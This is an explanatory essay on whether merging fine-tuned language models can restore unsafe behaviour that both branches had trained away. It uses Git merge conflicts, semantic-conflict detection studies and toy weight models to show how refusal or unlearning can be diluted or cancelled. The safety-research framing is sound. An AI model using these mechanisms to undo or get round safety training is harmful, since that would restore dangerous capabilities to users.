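# Merging separately fine-tuned models: can unsafe behaviour return after every branch removed it?

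## How branches of code and branches of model weights are merged

Model merging combines the weights of two or more separately trained neural networks into one network of the same size, with no further training. It needs little compute and none of the original training data, and the merged network takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe how merging went from a niche technique to a mainstream part of language-model development within about two years.

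Suppose a company has a language model that will explain how to make a nerve agent. Two teams each take a copy and train it, one for customer support and the other for writing code. Both teams also train their copies to stop giving these instructions, and both copies pass their safety tests. An engineer then averages the two sets of weights to get one model that does both jobs. If someone asks the averaged model how to make a nerve agent, will it still decline to explain?

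When programmers merge two branches of code, text that both branches deleted stays deleted. Most people's intuition is likewise that a merged model must lack an unsafe behaviour if both its parents lack it. Whether that is true depends on the details of how code and weights are merged.

### The three-way merge

Git, the version-control program that most programmers use, combines edited copies of a file by three-way merge. It compares two branches, which are the separately edited copies, with their ancestor, which is the last version they share (Git's term is the merge base). If a line appears in branch 1 but not in branch 2, Git has to check the ancestor to determine whether someone added the line in branch 1 or deleted it in branch 2.

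*A Formal Investigation of Diff3* (Khanna, Kunal and Pierce, 2007) sets out the procedure for diff3, the classic tool of this kind. The tool compares the ancestor separately with branch 1 and branch 2, each time finding the longest sequence of lines that the two versions share. Lines that match in all three versions are stable. The rest falls into chunks where at least one branch differs from the ancestor, and the tool handles each chunk separately. In the table below, x, y and z stand for the contents of one chunk, and the results come from Git's manual page, *git-merge(1)*.

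| What happened | Ancestor | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Merged file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither branch changed it | x | x | x | x |
| Only branch 1 changed it | x | y | x | y |
| Only branch 2 changed it | x | x | y | y |
| Both changed it alike | x | y | y | y |
| Both changed it differently | x | y | z | conflict: a person decides |

(Tools disagree a little about identical changes. Khanna and colleagues class them as a "false" conflict, and in their model the tool leaves such a chunk alone, while Git accepts the change without comment.)

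In an example from Khanna and colleagues, the ancestor reads 1 2 3 4 5 6, branch 1 reads 1 4 5 2 3 6, and branch 2 reads 1 2 4 5 3 6. Only branch 1 has anything between 1 and 2, so its "4 5" goes into the merge. The stretch between 2 and 6 differs in all three versions, so a person has to choose. If that person picks branch 2's version, the merged file reads 1 4 5 2 4 5 3 6, which repeats 4 and 5 and matches nothing either editor wrote. The procedure uses only the positions of the edits, not their purpose, so even a clean merge, one where the tool reports no overlapping edits, can bring back behaviour that one branch's change was meant to rule out (a semantic conflict).

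A merge treats deletion like any other change. If branch 1 deletes a line that opens a security hole and branch 2 leaves that line alone, the merged file will not contain it, no matter how much branch 2 changed elsewhere. The result is the same if both branches delete the line.

There is an exception, because Git compares the ancestor only with the final state of each branch and ignores the steps in between. Suppose the ancestor never had the bad line, both branches added it later, and branch 1 then removed it. Relative to the ancestor, branch 1 is unchanged and branch 2 has an added line, so Git includes the line in the merge without reporting a conflict. Git's documentation acknowledges that some people find this confusing. A Microsoft developer blog post (2018) explains the result as two changes minus one revert, which leaves a net +1 in favour of the change. A deletion is therefore only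 safe if the ancestor had the line. The nerve-agent case meets that condition because the ancestor model did give the answers, so by the rules for text the removal ought to survive.

### Weight deltas and adapters

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large language model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It keeps the list of weights as it was and shifts their values, so one can get the difference between a fine-tuned model and its ancestor by plain subtraction. With W₀ for the ancestor's weights and W₁ for those of branch 1, the weight delta is

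Δ₁ = W₁ − W₀

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) called the difference between fine-tuned and base weights a task vector, and proposed scaling it, adding it to other task vectors or subtracting it. Like a Git merge, this calculation ignores the intermediate steps, so two fine-tuning runs from the same base that end at the same weights have the same task vector.

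Instead of storing a full delta, many teams train an adapter, a small delta kept in a separate file, usually of the kind that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. The ancestor's weights stay frozen, and the delta for a weight matrix of d rows and k columns is a product BA, where B has d rows and only r columns and A has r rows and k columns. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. As *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) points out, BA times a fixed scaling factor is exactly the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, so any operation on full deltas can also be done with adapters.

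The same paper cites evidence that adapters merge less well than full fine-tunes, often with a large loss of performance. There is also a trap for the unwary: one has to merge the products and not the thin matrices. Averaging the two Bs and the two As separately and then multiplying gives

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each branch's own delta now has a weight of only one quarter, and the last two terms pair half of one adapter with half of the other, a combination that nobody trained.

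### Two formulas for merging weights

Linear merging takes a weighted average of the branches, with coefficients that sum to one:

W = c·W₁ + (1 − c)·W₂

Since W₁ is W₀ + Δ₁ and W₂ is W₀ + Δ₂, this is the same as W₀ + c·Δ₁ + (1 − c)·Δ₂. Task arithmetic drops the requirement that the coefficients sum to one:

W = W₀ + λ₁·Δ₁ + λ₂·Δ₂

For adapters, *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) gives the same sum layer by layer, with every λ equal to 1 by default. Ilharco and colleagues instead chose λ by testing values on held-out data for the tasks they cared about. That is sensible for those tasks, but if the held-out data contain no requests about nerve agents, the choice of λ does not account for such requests.

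The method works well for combining skills. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned image models on eight classification tasks and added the deltas in pairs. The merged models kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models. The best model that combined all eight tasks kept 91.2%.

One weight is enough to show how far the formulas depart from the rules for text. Say its value in the ancestor is 0.50.

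| What happened | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Rule for text | Average (c = ½) | Sum (λ₁ = λ₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changed it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only branch 1 changed it | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Both changed it alike | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Both changed it differently | 0.30 | 0.60 | conflict | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Averaging the two branches' changes to a weight matches the text rule when both branches made the same change, but it applies only half of a change that one branch made alone. Summing them applies a lone change in full but a shared change twice. No fixed pair of coefficients handles both cases, because carrying over a lone change from either branch requires each coefficient to be 1, while applying a shared change once requires them to sum to 1.

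The last row shows the main difference between merging weights and merging text. Git stops and asks the user to resolve a conflict between two different lines of code because they have no sensible midpoint. Weights are numbers, so they can always be averaged, as 0.30 and 0.60 can to give 0.45. Weight arithmetic therefore never has to stop at a conflict and always yields a model, though not necessarily a good one. More elaborate recipes such as TIES and DARE, which discard part of each delta before adding, also always return a model. A merging tool can still be designed to stop. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) extends Git to ask the user what to do when both branches changed the same group of weights, and averaging is one of the options.

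### Why averaging gives a working model at all

It is a little surprising that merging weights works, because a network's output depends on its weights in a highly nonlinear way, and the midpoint between two good networks could easily be useless. It usually is useless when the networks start from different random weights, partly because of the order of their hidden units. A layer of n units computes the same thing in any of n! orders, provided the connections move with the units, so nothing keeps corresponding units in the same positions when two networks are trained independently. Text has a milder version of this problem. Khanna and colleagues found that edits at opposite ends of a file can conflict when the text between them is repetitive, because diff3 then matches up the wrong lines. They prove that such edits never conflict if the text between them contains a line that occurs exactly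 once in each version. Fine-tuning from a shared ancestor mostly avoids the ordering problem, since each unit starts with the same position and function in every branch and tends to keep both.

Song and Zheng give the usual explanation in terms of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Take the straight line from W₁ to W₂ and measure the loss at every point on it. The barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the higher of the two losses at its ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the models have what researchers call linear mode connectivity, and any average of them is about as good as the worse of the two, or better. Song and Zheng also give a bound. If L limits how sharply the loss can curve, then the loss at the midpoint exceeds the mean of the two end losses by at most

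(L/8) · ‖W₁ − W₂‖²

Fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, so the distance in this formula is small for two branches of one model. If the distance doubles, the allowance quadruples. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) adds that fine-tuned copies share a long history of training and differ only in the last step, but that this does not guarantee a safe merge for an arbitrary pair.

That caution matters more for safety than for skills. The loss in these results is averaged over test data, so a low barrier on ordinary text is weak evidence about a behaviour that ordinary text rarely triggers. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*, call the performance of simple averaging "generally unsatisfactory", partly because the branches interfere with each other. They cite work by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues on a condition for merging well, which is that each delta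 should change the network's behaviour on its own separate set of inputs. Two teams that remove the same unsafe behaviour break that condition because both change the model's answers to the same prompts.

### Refusal training and unlearning

"Training away" a behaviour can mean refusal training or unlearning. In refusal training, developers train the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals, so that it learns to decline. The model may still have all the knowledge it had before, and a user who finds the right phrasing can sometimes get at it. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, so that no phrasing brings it out.

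One way to attempt unlearning with task arithmetic is to train a model to do more of the bad thing, then subtract the resulting delta. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted a scaled version of that delta from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from the original 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced the rate only to 1.8%, and a random delta of the same size had no effect. With their largest image model, subtracting a task's delta cut average accuracy on the targeted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a control task fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

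Ilharco and colleagues call all of this "forgetting", which may be too strong a word for the language model. The test counted toxic outputs among a thousand samples, so a model that could still write toxic text but rarely did would also pass. Distinguishing that model from one that had forgotten requires a test that tries to extract the knowledge.

What a merge has to preserve also depends on how unsafe behaviour was removed from the branches. After refusal training, both branches may still hold the dangerous knowledge, so the merged model's safety depends on the learned habit of declining. Successful unlearning removes the knowledge from both branches, but the ancestor still holds it, and the task-arithmetic formula includes the ancestor's weights, W₀, in full. With either method, the removal exists only in the deltas, and the merge scales it along with everything else in them.

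### Three ways a merge can turn out unsafe

In the simplest case, only one branch removed the behaviour. Team 1 trained away the nerve-agent answers, while team 2 worked on coding and left those answers unchanged. A text merge would keep team 1's deletion. An average with equal coefficients keeps only half of team 1's delta, which may be too little to stop the answers from returning, a problem called dilution.

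In the case that opened the section, both branches removed the behaviour. If the merged model shows it anyway, that is reintroduction, the much more surprising of the two failures. The branches changed alike in behaviour but almost certainly not in weights, because two teams with different data will arrive at different numbers nearly everywhere, even if both models decline in the same words. A text merge tool would report conflicts throughout. The weight formulas blend the numbers, and it takes testing or theory to find out whether the merged model still declines.

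The merged model can also do something unsafe that neither the ancestor nor either branch did. For example, branch 1 might learn to follow instructions it finds in documents but be unable to send email, while branch 2 learns to send email but ignores instructions in documents. The merged model might then follow instructions in a stranger's document to email information out. Programmers know this failure from merging code. *Verified Three-Way Program Merge* (Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri, 2018) describes a tool for proving that a merged program introduces no new unwanted behaviour. In models, this is the hardest of the failures to test for, because neither team had any reason to write a test for behaviour that its own branch never showed.

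## Evidence from software: clean merges that still break a program

Reintroduction can happen in ordinary code, with no weights involved. The short program below should refuse any request that appears on a blocklist.

```
1  def handle(request):
2      allowed = on_blocklist(request)
3      log(request)
4      start_timer()
5      if allowed:
6          return answer(request)
7      return refuse(request)
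```

`on_blocklist` returns True for a forbidden request, but line 2 stores that result as `allowed`. Line 5 therefore reads the flag backwards, so the program answers every forbidden request and refuses every harmless one.

Two programmers notice the fault, each on a separate branch. On branch 1, the programmer inverts the flag where the program computes it, so that line 2 reads `allowed = not on_blocklist(request)`. On branch 2, the programmer inverts it where the program uses it, so that line 5 reads `if not allowed:`. Either fix is enough, and both branches now refuse forbidden requests. Lines 3 and 4 lie between the two edits, so Git accepts both and reports a clean merge. This is what each version does with a forbidden request:

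| Version | `allowed` (line 2) | Condition in line 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | True | `allowed` is True | answers |
| Branch 1 | False | `allowed` is False | refuses |
| Branch 2 | True | `not allowed` is False | refuses |
| Merge | False | `not allowed` is True | answers |

For a harmless request every value flips, and the merged program refuses it, as the ancestor did. So the merged program behaves exactly like the ancestor on every input, although both branches had fixed the fault. Git's rules for merging text require it to keep a change that only one branch made, and it kept both such changes in full. A reviewer who looks at each edit separately will approve them all.

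If the programmers had edited the same line or neighbouring lines, Git would have stopped the merge and reported a conflict. It does this even when edits to neighbouring lines are harmless, which can be a nuisance. *A Characterization Study of Merge Conflicts in Java Projects* (Shen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) inspected 385 textual conflicts and attributed 65 to harmless edits on adjacent lines.

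Merging two fixes for the same fault does not always bring the fault back. In an example from *Symbolic Execution to Detect Semantic Merge Conflicts*, a function returns a sum that is one too small. One programmer adds 1 on the line that computes the sum, another adds 1 on the line that returns it, and the merged function returns a sum that is one too large. Sousa and colleagues and Shen and colleagues use nearly the same toy code. The merged function has a new error, which someone may notice, whereas two fixes that each flip a yes/no value would cancel out and restore the original fault.

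### Defining a conflict by behaviour

In *Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs* (1989), Horwitz, Prins and Reps assumed that any change in a branch's behaviour matters and that the merge must preserve it. They say two branches interfere if, for some starting state and some variable, the ancestor, branch 1 and branch 2 compute three different final values. No merged program can then agree with both branches.

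By this definition the double inversion is not interference, since both branches refuse the forbidden request. Two branches can never interfere over a yes/no decision taken by itself, because three programs cannot give three different answers when only two are possible. A correct merged decision therefore always exists, and if the merged program gets it wrong, the fault is in the merging method, not in a conflict between what the two programmers wanted.

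Horwitz and colleagues warned that a text merge may be unacceptable even when two branches do not interfere. They ran diff3 on an example in which both branches had only reordered lines, with diff3 set to merge regardless of conflicts. The merged program dropped one branch's change entirely. When they swapped the order of the two branches on the command line, the merged program no longer computed one of its two outputs.

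The definition of Sousa and colleagues also takes the merged program into account. Write O, B₁, B₂ and M for what the ancestor, the two branches and the merge output on the same input. The merge is semantically conflict-free if, for every input and every output:

- where B₁ ≠ O, M = B₁
- where B₂ ≠ O, M = B₂
- where B₁ = B₂ = O, M = O

On a forbidden request, O is "answer" and both B₁ and B₂ are "refuse", so M has to be "refuse". The merged program answers, which violates the definition. These conditions also imply that the merge must match the two branches wherever they agree, which *Symbolic Execution to Detect Semantic Merge Conflicts* lists as a separate rule. A merged model has to satisfy this rule in the nerve-agent case.

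A clean merge can also break behaviour that both branches preserved. Sousa and colleagues give a C program that asks for memory and then checks twice that it received some. One branch deletes the first check as redundant and the other deletes the second. Both branches are still safe, but the merged program has no check left and can crash. Da Silva, Borba and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests*, describe the same problem in an example inspired by a merge in the Java project Jsoup. A text-cleaning method called a whitespace routine twice, each branch removed a different call, and the merged version never called it. None of these edits was meant to change what the program did. Anyone who relies on two overlapping safeguards faces the same risk, because each makes the other redundant and separate branches may delete one each.

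Lira, Borba and colleagues (2025), in *RefFilter*, put these cases in separate classes. In one, the ancestor and both branches all give different values. In another, a branch changes a value and the merge loses the change, as with the double inversion. In the last, the merge changes a value that neither branch changed, as with the deleted checks.

Horwitz and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether an edit changes a program's behaviour, so any practical tool has to approximate. Their method marks everything that an edit might affect, which is safe but also flags harmless edits. It also worked only for a very small language with assignments, conditionals and loops.

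### Fixes that Git does not see

A fix can also disappear because Git compares only the end state of each branch with their common ancestor, so a change reverted on one branch can return in the merge. Microsoft's developer blog gives an example involving a switch in a configuration file. A feature malfunctions, so the team turns it off on its own branch and copies that commit to the main branch. Later the team repairs the feature, turns it back on in its own branch and merges into main. The merge brings in the repair but leaves the feature off. The switch on the team's branch is on, as it was in the ancestor, so Git treats it as unchanged and keeps the main branch's change to "off".

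Here the mistake leaves a working feature disabled, which is annoying but safe. With the settings reversed, the same mistake would enable a risky feature. If both branches turn the feature on and one turns it off again after an incident, the merge turns it back on. If the team then merges in the other direction, the bad setting also spreads to the branch that had corrected it. The Microsoft post shows this happening with the switch. It also shows that the result depends on how often people merge, although Git reports no conflict either way. If the team had merged once after the emergency and again after the repair, the switch would have ended up in the right position.

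The reversal does not have to be deliberate. In another example from the post, a list of furniture has four entries and a declared length of 4. Both branches add an end table and raise the length to 5. One branch then removes the bed and lowers the length back to 4. The merged list has four entries but a declared length of 5.

The definition of Sousa and colleagues does not catch the risky feature either. The branch that turned the feature off again behaves like the ancestor and the other branch does not, so the definition requires the merge to behave like the other branch. Only the history can distinguish a branch that tried a feature and rejected it from one that never had it, because the three end states are the same in both cases. A proposed addition to Git's FAQ, posted to the Git mailing list (2020), recommends rebasing, which replays a branch's commits one by one on top of the other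 branch and so also applies the reversal.

### How often clean merges fail

Shen and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular Java projects on GitHub and kept 208 that were real applications with a standard build system. These projects' histories contained 117,218 merges. The researchers repeated each merge with Git. If it was clean, they tried to compile the result, and if it compiled, they ran the developers' own tests.

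Git detected textual conflicts in 15,886 merges, or about 14%. Another 79 merged cleanly but did not compile, and 33 compiled but failed a test. Together, these 112 failures are about one in 900 of the roughly 101,000 clean merges. The test failures, which matter most here because only the program's behaviour was wrong, are about one in 3,000.

These figures are a lower bound. Shen and colleagues counted a test failure only if both branches compiled and passed the tests before the merge, and they used only the tests the developers had written. Those tests would have missed the double inversion unless one of them included a forbidden request. Seventeen of the projects appeared to have no test files.

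Sousa and colleagues cite a much higher figure from Brun and colleagues, who studied nine open-source systems and found semantic conflicts in 33% of textually clean merges, about 300 times the rate in the Java projects. Some of the gap must come from differences in what each study could compile and test, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. The experience of researchers who look for such conflicts supports a lower rate. *Symbolic Execution to Detect Semantic Merge Conflicts* describes them as "rare in the wild", so rare that the researchers gave up on random samples from GitHub and searched project histories for likely candidates instead. For popular, well-kept projects, a rate well under 1% seems more plausible than 33%.

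Rare conflicts can still do serious harm. An automatic merge may have caused a notorious bug in Apple's code for secure internet connections, where a line appeared twice. Several sources that Sousa and colleagues cite raise this possibility, but nobody has confirmed it.

### Finding conflicts with generated tests

Da Silva and colleagues built SAM, a tool that looks for semantic conflicts after a clean merge in Java. It compiles all four versions (the ancestor, the two branches and the merge) and has test generators write tests for each branch. It then runs every test on all four versions and reports a conflict if the results fit either of these patterns:

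| Pattern | Ancestor | The branch | Other branch | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The merge lost a branch's change | fails | passes | either | fails |
| The merge broke something that everyone had kept | passes | passes | passes | fails |

A test that sends a forbidden request and expects a refusal would catch the double inversion. It fails on the ancestor, passes on both branches and fails on the merge, which is the pattern for a lost change. The Jsoup example fits the other pattern. SAM does not need to know what the programmers intended in either case, because a test that fails on the ancestor and passes on a branch already records part of the branch's purpose.

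To evaluate SAM, the researchers collected 85 pairs of changes from 51 merges in 31 projects. In every pair, both branches had changed the same method, constructor or field. Six researchers worked in pairs to decide which changes really interfered, and wrote a test by hand to prove each case. They found 28 conflicts, of which SAM detected nine. It also raised three false alarms, two of which came from tests that gave different results between runs.

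One of the nine was in HikariCP, a library that manages a pool of database connections. One branch made the program count a new connection only if a variable called `retries` was zero. The other branch changed the starting value of `retries`, which had been zero. After the merge, the program stopped increasing its connection count but kept decreasing it, and a test that expected 10 connections got −30. According to *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (2023), such conflicts usually happen because one developer's code relies on something about the program's state that the other developer's change has made untrue.

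All nine detections came from the pattern for a lost change. The other pattern found nothing, but that may not reflect its value, because SAM generated tests only from the branches and never from the ancestor. In the cases SAM missed, some tests never reached the conflicting code because they could not construct the complicated objects it needed. Others triggered the fault but checked something irrelevant, such as whether an object existed when the fault was in its contents. With small manual changes to the tests, the researchers could have caught 13 of the 19.

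### Finding conflicts without running the program

Static analysis examines code without running it. The lightweight versions used in this research label each line of the merged program with the branch that changed it, then look for ways one branch's lines can affect the other's. An analysis that follows data can easily catch the double inversion, because branch 1's line sets the flag and branch 2's line reads it. However, many harmless merges contain the same pattern.

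Researchers have tried several such analyses on a common set of 99 labelled cases. Lira and colleagues ran an existing one and got 15 correct detections and 32 false alarms. Many of the false alarms involved refactoring, which means rewriting code without changing what it does. If a programmer only moves a tax calculation into its own function, the analysis still flags the changed lines. Yang, Horwitz and Reps, in *A Program Integration Algorithm that Accommodates Semantics-Preserving Transformations*, had identified the same limitation in the 1989 algorithm. Lira and colleagues built a tool, RefFilter, that discards a warning if one branch contributed only refactoring to it. This removed ten false alarms but also discarded the warning for one real conflict.

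*Comparing static analyses for improved semantic conflict detection* (Santos de Jesus, Borba and colleagues, 2025) tested nine analyses in all 511 possible combinations. The most precise was control dependence analysis, which checks whether one branch's code decides if the other's runs. The combinations that found the most conflicts added data flow analysis. The table's false alarms for the widest search are derived from the percentages in the paper.

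| Method | Cases | Conflicts found | Conflicts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (Da Silva and colleagues) | 85 | 9 | 19 | 3 |
| Static analysis (Lira and colleagues) | 99 | 15 | 13 | 32 |
| The same with RefFilter | 99 | 14 | 14 | 22 |
| Control dependence only (Santos de Jesus and colleagues) | 99 | 7 | 22 | 1 |
| Widest search (Santos de Jesus and colleagues) | 99 | 17 | 12 | 32 |

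(The last two rows imply 29 real conflicts and the rows above them 28, so the teams seem to have labelled one case differently.)

Santos de Jesus and colleagues compare their approach with earlier tools by quoting a precision (the share of alarms that are real) of 0.88 and a recall (the share of real conflicts found) of 0.59, but no single combination achieves both. Control dependence reached the 0.88 precision, calculated from just eight alarms, and found only 24% of the conflicts. The widest search had the 0.59 recall, but about two in three of its alarms were false. They also chose the best of 511 combinations on the same 99 cases they used to score them, so results on new code are likely to be somewhat worse. Still, generated tests did worse in their comparison than in SAM's own evaluation. The tests found two of the 24 conflicts in the 78 shared cases.

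More than a quarter of the cases in these collections are real conflicts, a far higher share than in ordinary merging. On a broader set of 1,087 merges, again with both branches editing the same method, the static analysis that Lira and colleagues used flagged 425. RefFilter discarded 91 of those warnings, and the researchers checked them manually and found that 68 were rightly discarded. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 334 are real. But if an analysis flagged 39% of all clean merges, and only one in 900 had a real conflict, developers would have to investigate about 350 warnings to find one real conflict, and most would soon stop using the tool.

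### From lines of code to weights

The behavioural definition applies to models almost unchanged, because it refers only to inputs and outputs. Here the output is whether the model declines a request. If the ancestor explains how to make a nerve agent and both branches decline, a conflict-free merge must decline too. Because this is a yes/no decision, the branches cannot interfere over it, and at least one set of weights always gets it right, namely either branch's own. A language model may decline a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, so the definition has to be adjusted to compare refusal rates over many attempts.

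SAM's test for a lost change also applies to models. A tester finds a prompt that the ancestor answers and a branch refuses, then gives it to the merged model. Models are easier to test than Java programs in one respect, because the input is text and the tester doesn't have to construct complicated objects. The test can still check the wrong thing, since a tester who looks only for a particular refusal phrase may miss an answer that follows it.

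The static methods work less well for models. They depend on most of the program staying the same, so that the lines each branch changed stand out. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, and each layer of a network feeds the next, so an analysis that checked whether branch 1's edits could affect branch 2's would flag every merge. Reordering hidden units is the equivalent of refactoring, since it can change thousands of weights without changing the network's behaviour.

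A text merge applies each edit in full, and the two inversions cancel only because both are applied in full. Weight merging scales the edits, so a removal can fail by being diluted, which has no equivalent in Git. Whether two removals in weights can also cancel each other, as the two inversions do, depends on the arithmetic of the deltas.

The low rate of conflicts in Java projects gives little reason to expect that fine-tuned models will merge safely. Branches of code usually merge safely because programmers mostly work on unrelated parts of a program, but two teams that each train a model to stop explaining nerve agents are deliberately changing the same behaviour.

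## Theory: what weight arithmetic does to a removal

In some kinds of model, two removals can cancel each other when the weights are merged, as the two inverted flags did in code. Toy models with a few weights and made-up numbers can show when a merge keeps a removal and when it undoes one.

### When the unsafe score is linear

Suppose a model explains how to make a nerve agent if a single number, its unsafe score, is above 0, and declines otherwise. Suppose also that the score is linear in the weights, so each delta shifts it by a fixed amount and half a delta shifts it half as far.

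The ancestor scores 4. Branch 1's delta lowers the score by 6 and branch 2's lowers it by 5, so the branches score −2 and −1 and both decline. Averaging them gives

4 − ½·6 − ½·5 = −1.5

and the merged model declines as well. This does not depend on the particular numbers. Let the ancestor's score be s, which is positive, and let the two deltas lower it by r₁ and r₂. Since both branches decline, r₁ and r₂ are each at least s. If neither coefficient is negative, the merged score is

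s − λ₁r₁ − λ₂r₂ ≤ s − λ₁s − λ₂s = s·(1 − λ₁ − λ₂)

which is zero or less whenever λ₁ + λ₂ is at least 1. In a linear model, then, every weighted average preserves a removal that both branches made, and so does adding the two deltas in full.

If the coefficients don't meet the proof's condition, the behaviour can return. With 0.3 for each branch, the merged score is 4 − 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.7, so the behaviour is back even though both branches had removed it. Coefficients this small are plausible. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.4 as the recommended value for task arithmetic when there are no held-out data to tune it on. For two branches that totals 0.8, which is less than the proof requires, but the merged score in this example is still −0.4 because both removals went further than they needed to.

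The proof also assumes that both branches removed the behaviour. If only branch 1 did and branch 2's delta doesn't change the score, averaging halves branch 1's change and gives 4 − 3 = 1, diluting the removal. Adding the deltas in full gives 4 − 6 = −2 and avoids the problem. But if branch 2's training made it more compliant, raising its score by 3, adding the deltas also fails, giving 4 − 6 + 3 = 1.

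Real removals probably do not dilute so evenly. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) interpolated linearly from models' original weights to their weights after unlearning parts of a text collection. For much of the way, the models still behaved like the originals, and they forgot strongly only past a threshold. They stopped reciting the text verbatim before they lost knowledge of its contents. A merge that keeps half of an unlearning delta could therefore produce a model that no longer recites a dangerous document but can still answer questions about it. That model would pass a test that checks only for the document's wording.

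For averages, the guarantee doesn't require a linear score. It only requires the safe region, meaning all the weights at which the model declines, to be convex, so that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The average of two safe branches lies on such a line, so it is safe too. The sum, W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂, can fall outside the region because it lies in the same direction from the ancestor as the average but twice as far away. Suppose a model has one weight w and an unsafe score of w², and the behaviour appears when the score is above 1. The ancestor has w = 2, and both branches move it to 0. The average is 0, which is safe. The sum applies the same correction twice, giving 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, which is past the other side of the safe region and has the same score as the ancestor, 4.

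### When two weights multiply

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by weights. In the smallest deep network, the input is multiplied by a weight a and then by a weight b, so the output is the input times ab. Suppose the unsafe score is ab and the behaviour appears when the score is above 0.2. The ancestor has a = b = 1, so it scores 1. The table shows three invented pairs of branches in which neither branch shows the behaviour.

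| What each branch did | Branch 1 (a, b) | Branch 2 (a, b) | Score of the average | Score of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set one weight to zero | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.25, behaviour returns | 0, removed |
| Flipped one sign | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0, removed | 1, behaviour returns |
| Flipped one sign and tripled the weight | (−3, 1) | (1, −3) | 1, behaviour returns | 9, behaviour returns |

Each branch blocks the signal by setting a different weight in the chain to zero. Averaging the branches sets the weights to (½, ½), which lets enough signal through to bring the behaviour back. Adding the deltas instead leaves both weights at zero, so the signal stays blocked.

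With flipped signs, the results are reversed. Adding keeps both flips, giving (−1, −1), and the two minus signs cancel, so the merged score equals the ancestor's. This is the blocklist program's double inversion in weights. Averaging happens to give (0, 0), which is safe.

So neither averaging nor adding is safe for both pairs. A coefficient of 0.6 on each delta would work for both, with scores of 0.16 and 0.04, but finding that out requires measuring the unsafe score. The same coefficient fails badly on the last pair, with a score of 1.96. No single coefficient applied to both deltas works for all three pairs, because it must be at least 0.55 for the zeroed weights and at most 0.36 for the tripled ones.

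Branch 1 changed only a, and branch 2 changed only b. A tool that looked for weights that both branches edited would find none, even when the behaviour returns in full.

### The cross term

For a real network, nobody can write the unsafe score as a short formula, but one can approximate it near the ancestor by a second-order expansion. Let g be the gradient of the score at the ancestor, which gives its slope along each weight. Let H be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which gives how much the slope along one weight changes when another weight moves. Then

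s(W₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂) ≈ s(W₀) + λ₁ g·Δ₁ + λ₂ g·Δ₂ + ½λ₁² Δ₁ᵀHΔ₁ + ½λ₂² Δ₂ᵀHΔ₂ + λ₁λ₂ Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

The terms with g are the linear model again. The two squared terms each involve a single delta, so testing each branch already accounts for them. The last term, the cross term, involves both deltas and is zero until the branches are merged, which is why two branches can each pass every test and still combine badly.

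For the score ab the expansion is exact. With the flipped signs, each delta lowers the score by 2 and the cross term is 4:

- adding gives 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 1
- averaging gives 1 − 1 − 1 + ¼·4 = 0

With the zeroed weights, each delta lowers the score by 1 and the cross term is 1. Adding the deltas therefore gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, and averaging them gives 1 − ½ − ½ + ¼ = 0.25. Without the cross term, all four merges would have been safe.

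One can find the size of the cross term without the Hessian, which is far too big to write down for a large model. If the expansion holds, the cross term equals the score of the summed model, minus the scores of the two branches, plus the score of the ancestor. With the flipped signs, that is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. This calculation requires building and testing the merged model.

Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, expands around a branch instead of the ancestor and asks how much worse the merged model does on that branch's own task. For branch 1 the extra loss is about half of

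λ₂² Δ₂ᵀH₁Δ₂ + 2(λ₁ − 1)λ₂ Δ₁ᵀH₁Δ₂ + (λ₁ − 1)² Δ₁ᵀH₁Δ₁

where H₁ is the curvature of branch 1's loss. The paper names these terms overlap, alignment and shrinkage. If branch 1's task is to decline dangerous requests, shrinkage is dilution. With equal weights it amounts to a quarter of the loss that discarding the delta altogether would cause. Alignment can offset it: if the two deltas are identical, the terms for an average are ¼, −½ and ¼ of the same quantity and cancel exactly. For a sum, shrinkage and alignment vanish and overlap remains in full, so adding two identical removals does as much damage as discarding them. That is what happened with the score w².

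Moayedikia proves that this formula is exact for quadratic losses, and also gives a two-weight example in which perpendicular deltas merge badly because the loss is steep along one of them. Earlier theorists had recommended perpendicular deltas as safe to merge. In a small transformer study, though, the formula tracked the damage from merging no better than the plain distance the weights had moved, so it is more useful for explaining how merges fail than for predicting which ones will.

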